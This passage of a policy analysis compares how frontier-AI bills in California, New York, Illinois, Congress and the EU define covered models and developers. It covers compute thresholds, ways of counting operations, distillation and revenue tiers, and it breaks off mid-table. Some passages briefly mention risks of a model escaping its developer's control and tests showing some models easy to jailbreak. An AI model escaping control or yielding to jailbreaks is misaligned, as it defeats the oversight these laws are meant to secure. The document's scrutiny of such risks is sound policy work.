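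| Sale of a model | Nothing in the definition | A buyer of the full rights becomes the developer |

The cross-reference is the riskiest part to copy. The definitions in the Illinois bill have no letters, so copying the clause unchanged would have pointed readers to a subdivision (i) that does not exist. The Illinois drafters instead referred to the defined term by name, which also keeps the reference correct if a later amendment reorders the section. Their two additions closely match sentences in the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, so the definition borrows from two states.

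Both versions also have a clause about the computing power a person "has used, or intends to use", which covers developers who are still training a model. The definition of a frontier model covers a model that "was trained" above a computing threshold, and a developer halfway through training has no such model yet. Someone copying the bill could delete the clause as redundant because the definition already contains a threshold, and that could make the law harder to apply to a developer until training was finished.

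The Illinois bill's mistakes are in its new material. It puts child-safety duties on any "large chatbot provider", meaning one with a widely used chatbot and at least $25 million in revenue, presumably to reach companies that build chatbots on other firms' models. But it defines a "child safety risk" as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". Read literally, the bill requires a companion-chatbot company that rents its model to write a plan for a risk that, by definition, its product cannot pose. The drafters used California's term, "frontier developer", where their own term, "provider", belonged, and never defined "provider".

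### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework calling for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also asked Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law, the Miami Herald reported. Some congressional offices wanted to see the framework in statutory language, and Anthropic's staff wrote a draft bill and gave it to a few of them. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October.

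*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale used in California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The company under evaluation could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also displace state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

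Advocates for AI safety, many of them usually sympathetic to Anthropic, were furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected their objections. Under the draft, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk.

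The evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He had similarly criticized Illinois's law in July, but blamed the state government's limited capacity. Congress has less excuse, because the Commerce Department could license evaluators, as the June draft had proposed. Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, though, including good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

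An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then gave a longer answer, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes point by point. Cimino said the draft put existing ideas into statutory form and left out newer ones that the company had not yet worked out. He argued that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He also promised to revise the preemption wording so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

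Cimino defended the harm threshold by saying that Anthropic had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". That is a fair description of the copying, but the threshold has a different effect in the new text. In SB 53 it helps to determine what companies must write about and which incidents they must report, so a high threshold mostly means less paperwork. In Anthropic's draft the same numbers determine when the government may stop a model, and the risk must also be imminent. A legislator who saw that the two definitions were alike could easily miss how much the effect had changed. Mowshowitz argues that the threshold was always a compromise and that the political balance behind it has since shifted. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to look at the threshold again.

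In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, saying that his team had exceeded its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, that the preemption language was too broad, and that he had not read the text himself (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, according to a Chinese report that reproduces his post (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). His account is credible, but it shows a hazard of company drafts. Congressional offices had a text that looked finished, so a hurried staff member could have pasted its preemption clause into a bill before anyone senior at Anthropic had checked it.

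Some critics object to companies drafting bills, whatever the wording. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls the draft a bad joke and opposes letting AI companies write their own laws. But the harm threshold that critics found too high came from a public legislature, not from Anthropic's staff. Secrecy is the better complaint, because legislators who know who wrote a clause can ask what its author stands to gain. Neither Workday nor Anthropic had publicly put its name to its text before reporters obtained it.

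### A template with its own repair clause

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published model legislation under its own name in 2024. The bill would have created a federal regulator for advanced AI and used numerical thresholds, including 10^26 operations. An online critic argued that the thresholds would at first cover models the group did not mean to regulate and later, as training became more efficient, might cover none.

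The group replied that its bill already dealt with this. A clause on rulemaking gave the regulator "the power to update or modify any of the technical thresholds", and it mentioned improvements in algorithmic efficiency as a reason to do so. The critic had apparently read the definitions and missed the clause. A drafter in a hurry could do the same, and copy the thresholds without the regulator's power to change them.

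Legislators have often left out that power, as California's did when they narrowed SB 53. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so with state laws displaced, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The June federal draft gave the department broad power to write rules, which Bullock counts among its main advantages over the state laws it copied. No legislature has enacted the Center for AI Policy's bill, so nobody has tested whether a regulator would use such a power well.

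### Whether copied text failed less often

In the few cases available, copied definitions had fewer obvious errors than newly written ones. Most of the passages that drew specific complaints about wording were new, including "specifically regulating" in the June draft, the preemption clause that Amodei disowned, and the mismatched child-safety definition in Illinois. Objections to the California wording that other drafters reused have so far mainly concerned its substance, especially the size of the harm threshold. The AI Civil Rights Act is an exception if its circular definitions came from the template.

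Copying did not protect a law from political failure, however. Colorado started from another state's text and had to replace its law, while SB 53, which grew out of California's own SB 1047, is still in force. The comparison is also biased in favour of copied text, because people usually copy text that has already survived a legislature. Lawyers may check familiar wording less carefully, so errors in it could take longer to find.

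The frontier laws are also too new to have been enforced much. If SB 53's definitions contain a serious mistake, New York and Illinois have probably enacted it as well, and each legislature would have to correct its own copy.

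## Defining the covered model by computing power

Other drafters have copied California definitions that depend on one number. SB 53 (text reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Drafters of such a test must choose the number, decide which operations count towards it, and settle who may change it later and in which direction. They can also add a cost test or a clause on distilled models.

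### Where the numbers came from

Most thresholds now in use go back to late 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and CSIS traces the high threshold in American bills to that order. The largest known training run at the time was GPT-4's, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the order's threshold. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, points out that the order's drafters meant the number to be temporary and open to revision after further consultation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using the number.

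The European Union added a computing threshold to its AI Act late in the drafting. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use and had no category for general-purpose models. National governments added provisions on general-purpose systems in 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for such models. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a lighter set of duties for all general-purpose models and a heavier set for those posing "systemic risk". They set the threshold for the heavier duties at 10^25 operations, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. On Epoch AI's list, four models announced by then had reached it: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

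Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither Europe nor the United States explained its choice of threshold in any detail. The Commission has said that the capabilities of models above its threshold are not yet well enough understood, but this reasoning would justify almost any threshold near the top of the 2023 range.

The two numbers also have different legal effects. In Europe, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In California the threshold is part of the definition, with no exceptions in either direction. A wrong number therefore does more harm in California, which may help to justify a higher one there.

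A drafter can also set a lower threshold for a dangerous field. The 2023 order used 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI bans certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological. SB 53 has no such provision, and it defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, so a model trained only on virus genomes would not be covered even at 10^27 operations. Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about small, specialised models therefore also applies to SB 53.

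| Law or bill | Threshold | Operations that count | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | More than 10^26, costing over $100 million | Training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | No clause |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | No clause |
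| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | More than 10^26, costing over $100 million | Training, with no rule for counting | Covered if distilled from a covered model at a cost of over $5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | As in SB 53 | No clause |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | All computation used for training, added together | No clause, but the Commission can designate smaller models |
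| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "substantial modification" | No clause |

### Counting the operations

Training the kind of model behind today's chatbots takes roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens operations. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, then about four more operations to work out how that parameter should change. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

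Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This training takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the American threshold. The company then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the company adjusts it according to which attempts succeed. SB 53 counts both stages, so the total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations and the model is a frontier model.

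It is less clear what counts as reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because generation does not change the model. If the company generates three attempts for each one that the model learns from, half of the 1.5 × 10^25 operations are used to generate attempts. A company that called this half "use" of the model would report 9.75 × 10^25 and fall outside the law again. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes generating the attempts, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding a short clause. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines expressly count the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

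Under a cumulative rule, a routine update can also take a model over the threshold months after its release, so the drafter should say when duties begin. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a company 90 days to publish its safety framework after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer.

A mistake in the unit could leave a law covering nobody. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, completes 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. If a statute set its threshold at 10^26 operations per second, a developer would need a million such clusters to reach it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this mistake when it described SB 1047's threshold in its analysis of SB 53, though SB 1047 itself had the unit right. Exponents can also be lost in copying. 10^26 often becomes 1026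 when pasted from a PDF, and text copied from the House file of the FRONTIER Act comes out as 10✖26, which is 260. Any AI model exceeds both numbers, so a careful drafter would also write the threshold in words.

### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Operations are harder to count when one company builds on another's model. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and had to add Alibaba's operations to its own, it might technically become a frontier developer. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes only about 4 × 10^20 operations, or four millionths of the threshold. Airbnb might not know that it had crossed the threshold, since Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's total. The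 problem is still hypothetical for at least one version, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 7.9 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

Airbnb could argue that it is not a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and Airbnb would have used almost none. The state could reply that this clause refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run without saying who must have carried it out. The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves the clause out. It covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a model using enough computing power, so Airbnb would lose its best argument. Leaving the clause out also makes the bill harder to apply to a company that is still training its first large model.

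Other drafters have set thresholds for how much computation the second company adds. SB 1047 made that company responsible once it used 3 × 10^25 operations and spent $10 million. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model once it uses more than a third of the original's training computation or, if it cannot find that figure, a third of the relevant threshold. Airbnb would be far below either limit. But Curl warns that app companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could also avoid the law by fine-tuning open models, and could then sell products close to the frontier with little oversight.

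Curl would add all the operations together but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that Microsoft is covered and Airbnb is not. He accepts that this has its own ambiguities. It seems reasonable for the clear cases, but a regulator would have to decide when a software company that fine-tunes models every week becomes an AI developer.

### Adding a cost test

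To be covered by SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act, a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. When those bills were written, the two thresholds were nearly equivalent. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4 × 10^25 operations, and Anthropic's comments suggest that training it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". If the cost was about $30 million, 10^26 operations would cost about $90 million at the same rate.

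The compute and cost thresholds move apart as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halves in two years, 10^26 operations will cost $45 million, and only a model trained with more than about 2.2 × 10^26 will meet both tests. A cost test therefore raises the effective compute threshold automatically. Legislators worried about covering start-ups may welcome that, but those worried about cheap, dangerous models should leave the cost test out, as New York did when it aligned its law with California's.

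Drafters also have to define the cost. A company that owns its chips pays less for each operation than one that rents them, so SB 1047 used average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Drafters must also decide whether to count failed runs and earlier experiments. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a cost of about $5.6 million for its V3 model, but that covered only the final training run. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, drops the compute threshold and uses only a company's spending, with minimums of $100 million over the past year and $5 million for one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. This is a test of the company, with the same strengths and weaknesses as a revenue test.

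### Distilled models

Distillation can produce a capable model with little training compute. Suppose a company has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model with one trillion active parameters. It uses that model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on that text. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25.

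The small model falls below the American threshold whether or not the company counts the operations used to generate the text. It exceeds the EU's threshold only if the company counts them, which brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25. Only a rule that adds the large model's own training would make the small one a frontier model in California. Curl thinks that the state may need such a rule. Otherwise, he argues, developers could train a large model and distil it into a smaller one that escapes the law. He admits that the rule would blur the line between models and that regulators might struggle to trace the computation.

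New York's legislature first wrote a separate clause covering a model distilled from a covered one if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At the prices above, training the small model in the example would cost about $5 million, so whether the clause covered it could depend on who paid to generate the text. The drafters also had to define distillation, and they required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. This meant comparing capabilities, which a compute threshold is supposed to avoid.

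New York dropped the clause in the chapter amendment. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it as part of the RAISE Act, but they cite the version the legislature passed before the amendment. They add that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, has the same criteria for operations, cost and distillation. A legislator reading their article might well mistake the clause for settled New York law and copy it.

A revived clause would need limits, because many developers now train partly on text that other models wrote, sometimes by accident, since the web contains so much of it. The definition could require that the developer deliberately used a covered model to generate a large part of the training data. But developers who distil a competitor's model without permission are unlikely to report it, and the competitor may be the only other party with evidence.

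### Who may move the threshold

SB 1047 would have let a state board update the law's scope by regulation. Under SB 53 only the legislature can do so. Curl writes that the California Department of Technology "can update this definition", but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold over two years.

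The department may also lack evidence about models just below the threshold. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. But if the threshold is too high, the state will receive the least information about the models that would show this.

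The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that Parliament or the national governments may block. It can also designate a single model without changing the threshold for others.

Under section 3(f) of the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold, but the bill gives no power to lower it. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years to see whether an increase is warranted, and any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

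There are good reasons to let regulators raise the threshold but not lower it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a statement in which Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, describes the bill as focusing on a handful of companies. More models cross a fixed threshold every year, so the threshold has to rise to keep the group small. A start-up below the threshold can raise money knowing that no regulator will bring it under the law, and only Congress can decide to cover more companies.

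But the next paragraph of the bill conflicts with that limit. It requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level best suited to covering the models that present catastrophic risk and leaving out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Hardware efficiency makes operations cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Algorithmic efficiency lets developers get the same capability from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. If the number of operations needed halved each year, a capability that took 10^26 in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027. An Under Secretary with good evidence that models of that size were dangerous could only leave the threshold where it was.

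A drafter could allow decreases in the threshold but require longer notice and a published finding of risk. The European approach of designating one model at a time would also work, and would not cover every other company at the same level of compute.

The power to raise the threshold also has a drafting problem. The bill's definitions are numbered (1) to (22), but section 3 refers to them by letter, so it authorises the Under Secretary to change the number in "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist. The definition of "frontier developer" cites the same missing subsection. The drafters probably converted an earlier list from letters to numbers, since L is the twelfth letter, the frontier model definition is paragraph (12), and the other letters match in the same way. A court would most likely reach the same conclusion. Two definitions are also circular. A frontier model's total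 includes computing for any "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a certain kind of change to a frontier model. This may do little harm, because the clause lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by name and they count in any case.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models, up to about mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Twelve organisations, seven of them American, made these models. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also took that many. It estimates that only two of the 33 took more than 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

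In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection counts a base model and its later versions as one, but SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report for each substantially modified version it releases, so the number of reports could grow considerably faster. The law firm Orrick also expects SB 53's scope to widen over time, and its *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the department's annual review as a response to the problem.

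Nobody outside the companies can say confidently how many models are now above 10^26. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was the largest for which Epoch AI had an estimate, at about 5 × 10^26. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest run by then would have been nearly five times that size. Companies may have slowed the growth of their training runs, or stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate them. Probably both are partly true.

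Outsiders often have to estimate a model's operations from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, and if that is too low by a factor of 2.2, the model is past the American threshold. A regulator can't enforce a threshold with estimates like these, so the statute has to require developers to count their operations, keep the records and show them to the state when asked.

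The lower threshold has now appeared in American drafts as well. The bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 used 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, complained that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That looks exaggerated, since the mid-2025 list shows only seven American developers that had reached 10^25. But a training run of that size costs about $9 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If the operations used to train a base model also count, a firm that fine-tuned Llama 3.1-405B would immediately exceed the threshold. The strength of Sacks's objection therefore depends as much on the counting rule as on the number.

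### What training compute misses

A model's capability also depends on its data, its design and the skill of its developers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give several examples of designs that need fewer operations, including Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard ones after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. These comparisons show that compute is an unreliable way to rank models near the top, but not that a model trained with a thousandth of the operations could compete.

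DeepSeek is the usual example of a risk below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time would have fallen outside SB 53, although tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a model that is easy to misuse can cause a catastrophe only if it is also capable of catastrophic harm, so these tests alone don't justify a lower threshold.

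Training totals also leave out the computation used to run a model. A developer can get better results without adding to its training total by letting a model work longer on a problem or by running many copies as agents that divide up a task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Those figures measure capacity and are weak evidence of how dangerous any one agent is. If developers get more of their improvements from running models longer or in greater numbers, a training threshold will cover less of what makes a system capable.

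A drafter can't fix this by counting the computation used to run a model toward its total. Customers decide how long to run a model, so its legal status could depend on who was using it, and a popular but harmless chatbot would soon pass any threshold. A drafter worried about large groups of agents would need a separate definition covering the systems a company deploys.

### Compute as a first filter

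Despite these faults, a compute threshold can be applied earlier than any other test. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use, so a law can impose duties before the model exists. Most firms can also tell in minutes that they are far below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who criticize compute thresholds, accept the need for a clear line and think a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty. They also warn that a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a model with avoidable errors. Developers have more reason to do this when the duties above the threshold are heavy.

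A capability test would define the covered model by what it can do, for example by its score on a test of skill at cyberattacks. This definition is closer to the danger than a compute threshold, and it would catch efficient or distilled models that the threshold misses. But somebody would have to test every model that might qualify, and the scores would depend on the prompts, the tools and the effort put into the test, so a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to put in little effort. SB 1047's first draft had a version of this test, and start-ups objected that they could not tell in advance whether they would be covered.

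Developer-based tests attach duties to the company and all its advanced models. They avoid most of the problems with counting computing power, including those that arise when a company distils its own models, but they would miss a small newcomer with a dangerous model.

It is better to use compute to decide who has to report and run tests, and to make heavier duties depend on the test results. If the threshold is slightly wrong, some companies then do unnecessary paperwork or a few models go untested, and a power to designate individual models can deal with the worst omissions. The EU's presumption comes closest to this, although it imposes the full set of systemic-risk duties on developers before anyone has examined the model.

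Mistakes in defining covered models would have more serious consequences under the newest federal bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a harmless model wrongly covered by its definition would have to wait for a licence. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to count computing operations as those laws require.

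The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include computing power. A company could then have to stop training at a given total, and whether it had broken the law would depend on whether generated attempts count as training. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the proposal "is built to adapt as the technology changes". A regulator that sets such limits would need the power to revise the counting rules as well as the limits, because developers keep inventing new stages of training.

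## Defining the covered developer by revenue and spending

A compute threshold identifies a model, but duties such as writing a safety plan and paying an auditor fall on a company, so frontier bills usually test the company's size as well. Anyone who trains a frontier model has some light duties, and developers above a set size have heavier ones. Drafters have to choose whether to measure size by revenue, spending on AI development or both, over one year or several, and for the company alone or its whole corporate group.

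The usual reason for a test based on company size is that compliance costs a firm with fifty employees about as much as one with fifty thousand, so the burden is greatest for small firms. Such a test also slows the growth in the number of developers covered, since cheaper computing takes more of them over a fixed compute threshold every year. A well-chosen test can also exclude businesses that aren't really AI developers. Airbnb, for example, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning an open Chinese model. Because it takes in more than $10 billion a year, a revenue test would group it with the leading laboratories, while a test of spending on AI development would probably exclude it.

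### Counting revenue and counting spending

Companies already calculate their revenue for investors and tax offices, and a start-up can tell without a lawyer that it is far below $500 million. The answer is less clear for a company near that threshold. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's model through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps 30%. The laboratory's revenue is $600 million if it counts the full payments and $420 million if it counts only its own share. Neither of the two federal texts from the summer of 2026 defines "gross revenue", so the laboratory could reasonably use either figure.

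A bigger weakness of a revenue threshold is that a laboratory can train a frontier model long before it sells anything, so the threshold would not cover the laboratory during that time. Spending starts as soon as the work does, and it tracks the scale of the models more closely than revenue does.

Spending is harder to count than revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, uses "AI-related development expenditures", meaning amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. These amounts count whether a company deducts them at once or spreads them over several years in its accounts. This is good drafting, because otherwise a firm could reduce its reported spending by changing its accounting method.

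The word "attributable" gives the company's accountants a lot of discretion. If a laboratory spends $2 billion on a data centre that both trains models and serves customers, it could attribute 40% to training and report $800 million, below the act's $1 billion threshold for heavier duties, or attribute 60% and report $1.2 billion, above it. A laboratory that trains on donated computers has neither paid nor incurred anything for them, so a developer that a government supplies with free computers might report very little. A drafter could address this by valuing computing at market prices, as SB 1047 did for its cost test.

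The definition also covers more than frontier models because it uses the broad meaning of "artificial intelligence" in a 2020 statute. A carmaker that trained one frontier model would therefore have to count its spending on driver-assistance software.

### The period and the corporate group

SB 53 uses revenue in the preceding calendar year, while the FRONTIER Act uses totals for the preceding 36 months and recalculates them on the first day of each month. A company that starts selling in January 2027 and takes in $60 million a month would become a large developer under SB 53 in January 2028. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's first revenue condition, more than $50 million, on 1 February 2027.

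A 36-month total also keeps a company in its tier for a while after sales fall, which makes sense if its models are still in use. The monthly recalculation is less helpful, because a company near a threshold could enter and leave a tier several times in a year. The drafters could have avoided that by requiring a company to stay in its tier for at least twelve months after qualifying.

A revenue test that counts only the developer's own revenue is easy to avoid. A parent company such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could put its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing to outsiders. SB 53 and both federal texts therefore add the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, although the federal wording of that clause needs proofreading. The revenue of investors who lack control still isn't counted, so a laboratory could take $3 billion from a large technology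 company for a minority stake and be measured only by its own revenue, which may be zero.

### How California and New York arrived at $500 million

California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while narrowing the bill to meet objections. In a fast-growing industry, the higher threshold mostly postpones the heavier duties. A company whose revenue triples every year takes about a year and a half to grow from $100 million to $500 million, and the duties then start only in the next calendar year. A frontier developer could release several models in that time.

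SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and to report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

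New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a large developer by its spending on computing rather than its revenue. A company qualified if it had trained at least one frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. When the legislature amended the act to match California's, it replaced this definition with the test of $500 million in revenue.

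Companies benefited from having the same threshold in both states. But New York's original test would have applied the main duties to a well-funded laboratory with no customers, and the new test doesn't.

### The revenue floor in the federal draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It followed the state laws closely, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" among its departures. In California that term covers anyone who trains a frontier model. Under the federal draft, a frontier developer and its affiliates also needed more than $50 million in combined revenue in the preceding calendar year, and a large frontier developer needed more than $500 million.

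Moving the revenue test into the basic definition excluded laboratories with no sales, which would otherwise have been small frontier developers with light duties. They owed nothing under any clause that used the term "frontier developer", however much they had spent and however capable their models were. If the draft's preemption clause had displaced SB 53, they would have been freed from their state duties too.

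Safe Superintelligence is one such company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by the spring of 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. Outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after what a release on Capitol Releases calls seven weeks of stakeholder feedback, they removed the minimum threshold from the basic definition. Any entity that trains or starts to train a frontier model is now a frontier developer. Two higher tiers use a two-part test, and each carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

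| Tier in the July text | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new or substantially modified model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
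| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The $50 million figure appears in both texts, but the rules differ. In the June text, it was a condition for any coverage and applied to a single year. In the July text, it applies only to the large tier and is a three-year total, or an average of about $17 million a year.

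Trahan has since published a revised version. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, but Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to him, so the tiers may change again.

### Four invented firms

The table below applies three texts to four invented companies. Each company has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The date is 1 January, so the last calendar year is the final 12 of the 36 months. None of the three texts sets a threshold for a single year's spending.

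| Firm | Revenue, last calendar year | Revenue, 36 months | AI development spending, 36 months | SB 53 | June discussion draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
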